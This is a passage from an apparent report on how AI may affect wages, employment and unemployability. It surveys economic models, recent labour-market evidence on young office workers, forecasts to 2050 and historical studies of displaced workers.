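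Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, argues that demand for human work would fall to zero only if none of anyone's spending paid for human work at any stage, from the farm to the shop. If AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and workers received at least 30 per cent of what people spent on the rest, such as elder care and live performance, workers would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all income. This is a sound argument against a fall to zero, but a much smaller fall could make many people unemployable. If workers receive about two thirds of income now, the economy would have to become about 15 times as large for 4.5 per cent of it to match their present total pay.

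### Korinek and Suh: a race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. The economy needs all the tasks, so doing more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

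An economy might have ten machines for every worker, each as good as a worker at any task it can do. While machines can do only half the tasks, people must do the other half, so labour is scarce and well paid. As automation spreads, the machines have more tasks to cover and the workers crowd into fewer. Once machines can do 10 out of every 11 tasks, every task gets the same amount of effort, and adding a worker is worth no more than adding a machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations with ten machines per worker, wages rise until machines can do more than 80 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent, so workers could benefit from automation for decades and then lose all those gains near the end.

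Investment can delay or prevent the drop, because more machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer again. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, and they base the lengths of the two AGI scenarios on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
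| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share within a few years, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages remain above zero after the collapse. With the paper's starting values, they settle at about 36 per cent of their initial level, while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero.

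Some tasks may always be too complex for machines. If so, with the same values, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 per cent. Above 18 per cent, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks still need people. In his summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek also stresses that wages can fall without full automation.

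These results depend on what else the model includes. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research, wages can start rising again after the collapse, and very quickly. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but do not combine them in one model.

They also consider workers of different skill, each able to do tasks up to a certain complexity. As machines overtake one worker after another, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everybody else earns only what a machine would. This group of low earners resembles Amodei's underclass, except that "complexity" here means difficulty for a machine. Walking over rough ground, for example, is much harder for a machine than arithmetic, so the people whom machines overtake first need not be those with low IQ scores.

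Korinek and Suh's model makes two simplifications that matter for unemployability. It assumes machines are equally good at every task they can do, so people have no comparative advantage once machines can do everything. It also has no wage floor, so the harm to workers appears as low pay instead of unemployment.

### Restrepo: work that growth does not need

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that in the distant future, enough computing power can do any work, including physical and social work, and that its supply keeps growing without limit. Some work takes much more computing power than other work, which leaves room for comparative advantage.

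Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else it becomes extraordinarily expensive. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows without limit. He suggests it may include hospitality, literature, customer support and academic economics.

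In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, the supply of that work would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until using computing power for it became profitable. People can still do bottleneck work alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

Wages then depend on how much it would cost to use a machine instead. Suppose the computing power needed to match an hour of a nurse's work could earn $30 elsewhere. The nurse can earn up to $30 an hour, because a hospital that had to pay more would use the machine. If 100 such nurses earn $3,000 an hour between them and the owners of computing power earn $2,000, labour's share of income is 60 per cent. If computing power then grows a hundredfold, its owners earn $200,000 while the nurses still earn $3,000, so labour's share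 falls to 1.5 per cent.

In Restrepo's model, unlike Smith's, the value of a unit of computing power levels off instead of rising forever, so wages stop growing too. People in jobs that only people do earn less than a machine to do the work would cost, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs.

Yet Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI. If they did not, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as before and earn their old wages. This argument treats only computing power and human skill as scarce. In Korinek and Suh's model, people also need machines to work, and renting one becomes much more expensive once it can earn money without a worker, so wages fall to about a third of their old level. Land, energy and equipment would become more expensive for the no-AI zone in the same way. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other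 resources are scarce, although he expects AI to expand the supply of many of them.

Some workers can also lose a lot even if the total rises. Wages change gradually if computing power limits automation, so workers have time to move to other work. But if software is the limit, a breakthrough can automate the last task a group of workers still does, and their pay drops suddenly.

The labour share may take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo estimates that all computers together can perform about 10^21 operations a second and one human brain 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take at least 16 years to catch up. Computers could replace people much sooner if software needs fewer operations than a brain does for the same work.

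### Physical work

Korinek and Suh's measure of complexity helps explain why office work may be automated before building work. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy. They expected people to keep such advantages for at least a decade, which has now passed. Korinek and Suh expect the methods behind recent AI to help robots do irregular manual work too, so people will probably lose these advantages eventually.

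Construction workers on US data centres now earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other projects, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*. Some electricians earn $260,000. This fits Restrepo's prediction that workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do will earn large but temporary premiums.

The United States needs about 300,000 additional electricians over the next decade and 200,000 more to replace those who retire. Together, that is only one job for every 400 Americans of working age. Cleaning, delivery, repair and the rest of construction employ many more people. But if millions of office workers moved into these fields, pay would fall for everyone in them, as it does in Korinek and Suh's model when workers crowd into fewer tasks.

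An electrician has to understand wiring diagrams, do calculations and usually pass a licensing exam. Cleaning and labouring require less reasoning and more stamina. A healthy 25-year-old with poor school results might do well in this economy, while a 58-year-old accountant with a bad back might not.

### Services that people want from people

A robot could play the violin perfectly and some of the audience would still prefer a human. The economist Philip Trammell shows how far such a preference could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

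10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and people at most 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before. If L stays at 1, people spend 9 per cent of their money on human services when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10. Machine-made goods have become so plentiful that they are almost free.

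Trammell nevertheless doubts that human services will keep labour's share high. Other things, such as beaches and historical artefacts, will stay scarce too. People may also never get enough of some machine-made goods, such as extra years of life. Human services also take up the customer's time. Few people would ride a slow, bumpy horse to work even if it were free, and a live concert might one day seem just as unappealing beside what machines offer.

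Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more hopeful. As people get richer, they spend more of their money on what he calls the "relational sector", which covers everything that people value partly because a human provides it. He includes nursing, teaching, childcare, therapy and hospitality as well as art. Starbucks, for example, tried to run its cafes with fewer staff and more automation, then reversed course and hired more baristas. Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid 44 per cent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21 per cent more for an AI-made one.

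The experiment is better evidence of a market for human art than of one for human nursing. A patient may want a nurse's company and still prefer that a machine set the dose. Spending by the rich today is also weak evidence, because they have never been able to buy a machine that teaches or comforts as well as a person.

The number of jobs depends on which services people still provide. US arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of GDP, and their workers receive less than 0.6 per cent of GDP, or about 1 per cent of what Americans earn from work. Health care, at 18 per cent of GDP, could support far more jobs. But customers' time also limits the number. If every adult worked 35 hours a week in one-to-one services, each would need someone to look after, teach or entertain for all 35 hours. Small children and frail old people do need that much attention, but most adults would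 find it exhausting to receive.

Care work is the most promising option for people with low IQ scores because it depends largely on patience, reliability and warmth, though not everyone with a low score has those qualities. Teaching and nursing also require qualifications. Korinek and Suh suggest that society might reserve the jobs of judge, priest and lawmaker for humans, but there are few of these jobs and they mostly go to educated people. In entertainment, a few stars might collect most of the money.

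### Jobs not worth automating

Restrepo suggests that much of today's work "may never be automated" because computing power will be more valuable in other uses. Lichtenberg turned this possibility into a prediction about most jobs. But work can still be automated even if growth doesn't depend on it. Restrepo lists customer support as supplementary work, for example, yet firms will automate it if a chatbot can do it with very little computing power. People will keep only the jobs they do for less than a machine would cost.

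In a model without a wage floor, this refuge can employ everybody, because pay falls until firms prefer people to machines. It requires no particular talent, though it pays best for work that would take machines a lot of computing power, which may include much that people find easy. With a wage floor, the refuge can disappear. If a machine can staff a hotel desk for $8 an hour and the minimum wage is $15, the hotel will replace its receptionist with the machine. She could keep the job if a subsidy covered the other $7 an hour, or if guests would pay that much extra to have her there.

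## How much specialised work has AI taken so far, and what do forecasters expect?

By late 2026, AI could do some of the hardest tasks in medicine and software better than many professionals, but there was little sign that large numbers of professionals had lost their jobs. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, a level that the Federal Reserve associates with full employment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). The clearest change is that employers have hired fewer young people for office work since 2022, though economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

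### What AI can do, and what the law lets it do

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who had reference materials. A generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist, so the AI's lead over the doctors who would treat them is probably smaller. But the AI also did better on more typical emergency cases, where it was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

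Patients cannot simply switch to the better diagnostician, because the law limits who may prescribe. In the same month, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Rules like these slow the loss of doctors' work, but each stage of the pilot needs less of a doctor's time than the one before.

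Programmers need no licence, and their work has changed faster. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) mentions Spotify's announcement that most of its developers now only review AI-written code. Reviewing is still work, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in his July essay that no occupation on the US government's list has all its tasks handled by Claude, the company's AI.

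### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations in five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

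Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19 per cent fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

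The rate at which young workers leave jobs in occupations exposed to AI has fallen since 2022, at least as much as in other occupations, but firms are hiring fewer of them. Some companies have still announced large layoffs, such as Meta, which planned in May 2026 to cut a tenth of its staff. But Meta and Oracle are also spending enormous sums on AI, so some of their employees may have lost their jobs to pay for the technology before it could do their work.

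Some of the details point to AI as a cause. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and held steady or grew where they mostly work with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified these occupations from records of conversations with Claude. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, or allow for remote work and for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

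Other details make the cause less certain. Occupations that employ many graduates have done badly in general. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9, which is more plausibly due to chance. It is hard to know which figure to prefer, because AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, and adjusting for education may therefore remove part of AI's own effect.

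The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and young workers' employment in them began to fall behind in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. It has since fallen by about 30 points in relative terms. The first 13 or so, lost by November 2022, only returned the exposed occupations to where they had been in 2018 and 2019. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17, although lasting damage to education during the pandemic might explain some of them.

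Between 2022 and 2024, the gap grew to 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large national survey, where the true figure could easily be zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than most firms and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the 19 per cent probably overstates what has happened nationwide.

In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers are graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI appears among workers up to age 30, not just 25. A few years of experience may therefore protect workers in these occupations, such as clerks, less than workers in occupations with more graduates, such as analysts.

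Payroll records show which jobs firms fill, but not what happens to the people they don't hire. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, gives some evidence on this by linking degree records to earnings records, so it also covers graduates working outside their field, such as a computer science graduate working in a café. It found that graduates of the subjects most exposed to AI became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job soon after leaving college, and earned 13 per cent less.

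Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, explains that earnings fell partly because more graduates went to work in shops, hotels and restaurants instead of information and professional services. The gaps narrow over the following years as graduates change jobs, but do not close within the study period. Earnings in the most exposed subjects had started to weaken before ChatGPT was released. These graduates are having a worse start, but most are plainly employable, and some of the jobs they take might otherwise have gone to people without degrees.

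The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over the past three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, but it was higher in 2017 and higher still after the financial crisis.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit, estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its path from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

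The two organisations also conclude that employers are hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual number of white-collar jobs and the number there would have been if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. The researchers name two other reasons why it might not have: higher interest rates made expansion more expensive, and many firms overhired in 2021 and 2022. The figure also doesn't mean that 1.5 million people are out of work, since many of those who would have filled the missing jobs may be among the 4.4 million who found other jobs.

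*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on retraining and similar programmes. The organisation therefore has some stake in the size of the problem. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Studies that find little or no effect

The strongest evidence against blaming AI comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as law, accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

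Two years on, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. Eighty-five per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced it more than other workplaces.

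Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users changed occupation more often, especially into IT support and clerical jobs that require no formal qualification. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. This is slight evidence for the hopeful view that AI gives people access to expertise they lack, although people who try new tools early may be more likely to change jobs anyway.

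Broady and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that employment in the 38 occupations where Microsoft's Copilot seemed most useful grew by 4 per cent between 2019 and 2024, to 8.62 million. In 35 occupations where Copilot was least useful, employment ended slightly below its 2019 level. This is weak evidence about generative AI, because ChatGPT did not exist for the first three of those five years, and employment in the 38 occupations had begun to slip by 2024.

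Their paper is more useful as a check on an older forecast. In 2017 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne classed 47 per cent of American jobs as at high risk from computers. Broady and colleagues could follow 36 of the high-risk occupations, and employment in them fell by an average of 3 per cent between 2019 and 2024. It fell by 51 per cent for telemarketers and 47 per cent for switchboard operators, but rose by 131 per cent for fashion and other models. Without the models, the average fall is about 6 per cent. Some of the occupations Frey and Osborne picked out were collapsing, but 15 of the 36 had at least as many workers at the end of the period as at the start.

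In the essay that Lichtenberg describes, McCrory found that unemployment among people in jobs that Claude does much to automate had not risen relative to unemployment among everyone else. He saw no significant effect from AI on the US labour market and expected none on unemployment within a year. A month earlier, his chief executive, Amodei, had suggested that lasting job losses on a large scale might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both may be right, since Amodei was describing the future rather than the present.

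In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, compared pay and employment in 321 occupations up to 2025. They found no effect on employment, but estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the occupations that use Claude most. The fall was larger among the lowest-paid quarter and absent among top earners. If this result holds up, AI is already slowing wage growth for people with modest earnings but not for specialists. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had data on individual salaries, found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI.

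### Why the results differ

Most of these findings can be true at once. Suppose an exposed occupation would otherwise have 1,000 workers, 80 of them aged 22 to 25. A 19 per cent shortfall among the young workers is about 15 people, or 1.5 per cent of the occupation. Anyone who counts the whole occupation, as the Chicago researchers did, will hardly notice the shortfall, especially if the number of older workers is growing.

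McCrory's comparison would also miss those 15 people, because unemployment by occupation is a poor way to detect jobs that nobody was offered, though it detects layoffs well. US statistics classify the unemployed by their last job, so a graduate who never got a first job as an analyst does not count as an unemployed analyst. She counts as employed if she works in a shop, and as outside the labour force if she goes back to university.

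The Danish result conflicts more directly with the American payroll study, because the two make different comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations. If office work suffers for some reason other than AI, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, they may wrongly attribute the decline to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces within occupations, which avoids that mistake but could miss effects that AI has on all workplaces alike. For example, if every law firm stopped hiring trainees because its partners expected AI to do the work soon, firms with and without AI would look the same, and the Danish method would show no effect even though AI caused the whole decline.

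The Danish data also stop in December 2024, when workers mostly used chatbots that answered questions. Firms can now give an AI agent a whole assignment. In the United States, the shortfall among young workers has grown since 2024. Using records from 2025 and 2026 to repeat the comparison of Danish workplaces would do more to settle the dispute than another count of occupations exposed to AI.

None of these researchers has followed rejected applicants for long enough to show whether any of them became unemployable.

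### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models what AI might do to the US economy by the start of 2030. In the model, AI can take over the cognitive work done by managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up about 62 per cent of all workers, but not the work everyone else does. As AI spreads, people leave cognitive jobs and look for others, and unemployment rises if they leave faster than the rest of the economy can take them on.

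| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers instead of helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
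| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The researchers say their scenarios are not predictions, and they give no probabilities. Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10 to 20 per cent unemployment that Amodei warned of in 2025.

Much depends on how quickly displaced people find work in a new occupation. The scenarios assume that finding such work takes about three months, six months and a year, by the researchers' conversion. These figures are largely guesses, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure the actual time.

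In the extreme scenario, pay rises by a third for builders and electricians and falls for office workers. This is nearly the opposite of the least able becoming an underclass, but it follows from the model's assumptions that robots do not improve rapidly and that everyone within a group earns the same wage. A displaced manager who becomes a builder, for example, immediately earns a builder's full pay. Because the model does not distinguish between more and less able workers, it cannot show whether some workers would never find a job.

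Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who read a draft disagreed about which of its three scenarios to take seriously. Some considered the extreme one a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated changes already visible in the data. Typical answers from the 10,980 US adults Anthropic surveyed imply something close to the substantial scenario. The three scenarios differ little before 2028, but Korinek told Axios that he expects the next year or two to reveal how fast AI is improving and spreading (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

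The consultancy McKinsey expects different people to lose out. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) forecast that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) in shrinking occupations may have to change occupation. More than 70 per cent of the shrinking employment is in the lower two fifths of the pay scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport, while about 60 per cent of the growth is in the upper two fifths. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential. McKinsey's forecast is closer to Amodei's picture than Anthropic's model is, although people can gain a certificate more easily than they can gain ability.

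### Forecasts to 2050

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts and others about how AI would affect the US economy under three speeds of progress, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people can. The average economist gave a 61 per cent chance of moderate or rapid progress. AI experts gave 62 per cent, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 55 per cent.

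Labour force participation was 62.6 per cent in 2025. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports the economists' median forecasts for 2050 as 59.2 per cent if AI progress is slow, 57.0 if it is moderate and 55.0 if it is rapid. An ageing population would lower participation even without AI, so the best guide to AI's effect is the difference of about 4 percentage points between the slow and rapid forecasts.

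The economists were quite unsure how rapid AI progress would affect labour force participation. Their 10th to 90th percentile range was 54.7 to 62.3 per cent for 2030 and 45.5 to 61.0 per cent for 2050, according to HCAMag. At the top of the 2050 range, participation would barely have changed, but at the bottom, more than half of all adults would neither have a job nor be looking for one.

Forecasters expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in the rapid scenario, in both 2030 and 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Together, the median forecasts imply that about 52 of every 100 adults would have a job in 2050, compared with 60 now. Most of the people without work would be outside the labour force. Some might have retired early because a richer economy let them afford to, and others might have stopped looking for work because nobody would hire them, but the forecasts do not separate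 these groups.

The economists expect half of all adults to keep working in a world where robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people, which is odd. Korinek and Suh's model suggests that wages would collapse in such a world. The economists may think that firms and regulators will adopt the machines slowly, or that people will keep paying for human company and care. They may also have found the scenario too strange to think through fully.

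In a different survey, from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This test is met only when AI passes that level in the last remaining occupation, which could be decades after it surpasses nearly all programmers.

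Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that almost two thirds of the US economists polled in May 2026 were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years. A quarter thought it would not, and fewer than a tenth thought it would. But more than half expected AI to reduce what many highly skilled workers can earn. Acemoglu, who was among the uncertain, suggested that skilled people who lose their work may adapt better than others and "take jobs away from low-skill workers".

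## What happens to specialists who lose their occupation, and whom do they push aside?

Occupations that shrank in the past provide good evidence that most displaced workers adapt, as Acemoglu expects skilled people to do. There is less evidence that displaced workers take jobs from less skilled people, and most of it comes from years when jobs were scarce.

### Typists and machine fitters in Sweden

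In 1985, 13 per cent of Swedish employees worked in occupations that were about to shrink sharply, such as typist, telephone operator, machine fitter and seamstress. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), Edin, Evans and colleagues used official records to follow 877,324 people aged 25 to 36 that year. They counted an occupation as declining if US employment in it had fallen by more than a quarter since the mid-1980s, and confirmed that the same occupations had shrunk in Sweden. They then compared workers in declining occupations with others of the same sex, age, schooling, pay and county.

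Between 1986 and 2013, people who started in a declining occupation earned about 5 per cent less than similar people in other occupations. They also spent about six months less in work, out of an average of 23 years. Part of that gap may reflect the kind of work they did rather than its decline. Compared only with people in similar occupations and industries, they lost about 2 per cent of earnings and two months of work.

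Most people coped by changing occupations. Only 29 per cent of everyone in the study still worked in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and starting in a declining occupation roughly halved the chance of staying in it.

Workers in the bottom third of their occupation's pay scale did much worse than average, losing 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of work. Edin and colleagues think this is because people who were weak in their old occupation also tend to look weak to employers in the next one, so they take longer to find a job. A simple theory that leaves out search time predicts that the best workers lose most, because an excellent typist is unlikely to be an equally excellent cashier, while a poor typist has little to lose by switching.

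Losing 1.3 years of work out of 28 does not make someone unemployable, but that figure is an average, and the published averages cannot rule out much larger losses for a few people. The average would be the same if 6 or 7 people in every 100 each lost 20 years and the rest lost nothing. Registered unemployment and state retraining account for only about a fifth of the time the bottom third lost. The researchers had no data on the rest, which could include private study, job searches without benefits and time outside the labour force.

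Sweden also spends heavily on helping people change jobs, which may have kept the losses down. The same researchers found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise.

### Slow decline and sudden loss

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms shrank in the early 1980s. Several years later, these workers still earned about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise.

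Some of the difference arises because the Swedish figure is an average over everyone who started in a declining occupation, including people who never lost a job. If one typist in five loses a quarter of her pay and the other four lose nothing, the average loss is 5 per cent.

How fast an occupation shrinks also matters. When the decline takes 30 years, employers can manage much of it by hiring fewer people and letting older workers retire. Other workers move to new jobs without becoming unemployed. When a plant closes, hundreds of people with the same skills start looking for work in the same town in the same month, and local shops lose customers too.

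The automation of American telephone exchanges was unusually sudden. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the US network, usually converting a smaller city all at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that the number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent after conversion. Feigenbaum and Gross traced the operators across censuses using family trees from a genealogy website, which let them follow even women who had married and changed their names.

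Ten years after the switch, operators who had been over 25 at the time were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than they would have been without it. Among operators of all ages who still had a job, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch. A 1933 government survey covered 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. After a year, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work in other industries, often at lower pay. The other 27 had no job.

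Young women who reached working age after the switch did about as well as those before them, becoming typists, secretaries and waitresses instead of telephone operators. But the estimate is rough, and Feigenbaum and Gross could only just rule out a fall in these women's employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

AI may be causing sudden job losses. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an October 2026 Goldman Sachs report on Americans who had lost jobs since 2025 in occupations exposed to AI. The report found that these workers took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people.

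These early figures come from a government survey that recorded who was back in work by January 2026. Hardly anyone who had lost a job since the start of 2025 could have been searching for a full year by then, so the one-year figure is the least reliable. Some of these jobs may also have disappeared for reasons other than AI.

The same survey gives figures for all displaced workers who had held their job for at least three years before losing it in 2023 to 2025. By January 2026, 72.9 per cent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. About half of those who had moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the previous survey.

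Specialists have some protection. In Goldman's earlier research on four decades of job losses to technology, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other displaced workers. Fortune (2026) attributes this to their readiness to change occupation and move into more analytical work. Such moves may become harder if AI does the analytical work too. Edin and colleagues point out that the declines they studied mostly did not affect the most skilled occupations. A surgeon or patent lawyer who has spent ten years acquiring skills useful in only one profession could lose much more than a typist did.

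Even if AI improves steadily, the layoffs may come in bursts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. Losing a job in a downturn also costs workers more. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimated that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost earnings equal to 1.4 years of their old pay when national unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 per cent.

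### The cascade

When displaced specialists take easier jobs and the people they push aside do the same to others, economists call it a cascade.

Suppose an economy has five workers and five jobs. Employers agree on who is most able and always hire the best applicant. Each worker can do their own job and any easier one, and pay for each job is fixed. AI then takes over programming.

| Worker, most able first | Before | Number of other jobs fixed | Demand grows by one receptionist |
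|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Engineer, $60 an hour | Engineer, $60 | Engineer, $60 |
| Ben | Programmer, $50 | Bookkeeper, $40 | Bookkeeper, $40 |
| Cara | Bookkeeper, $40 | Receptionist, $30 | Receptionist, $30 |
| Dev | Receptionist, $30 | Packer, $20 | Receptionist, $30 |
| Eve | Packer, $20 | No job | Packer, $20 |

If the number of other jobs is fixed, Eve becomes unemployed even though no machine can do her work. Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve together lose $50 an hour, which is what the programming job paid. Ben loses only $10 of that, while Eve loses everything she earned.

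In the last column, cheaper software lets firms serve more customers, and one firm needs a second receptionist. Cara takes that job, which stops the cascade, so Dev and Eve keep theirs. An extra packing job would also have kept Eve in work, but Ben, Cara and Dev would all have moved down. An extra engineering job would have helped nobody, because only Ana can do that work and she already has a job. Growth therefore protects Eve only if it creates work that someone in the chain can do.

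The example makes the cascade look more certain than it is. Ben might be a worse receptionist than Dev, and an employer might reject him because it expects him to leave as soon as he finds something better. He might also refuse to do bookkeeping. Ben would then be out of work, and Eve would keep her job. The older telephone operators who stopped working were in a similar position to Ben.

A lower wage floor could also save Eve's job, if a firm would employ both her and Dev as packers for $12 an hour.

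A cascade can begin without a layoff. If Ben retires when AI takes over his work, nobody has to move down, but the graduate who would have replaced him has to start elsewhere, as some American graduates have recently done in shops and restaurants.

### The "great reversal" after 2000

In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue that after the technology bust of 2000, US graduates moved into less skilled jobs and displaced less educated workers. They attribute this to graduates having finished much of the work of installing computers and reorganising firms around them.

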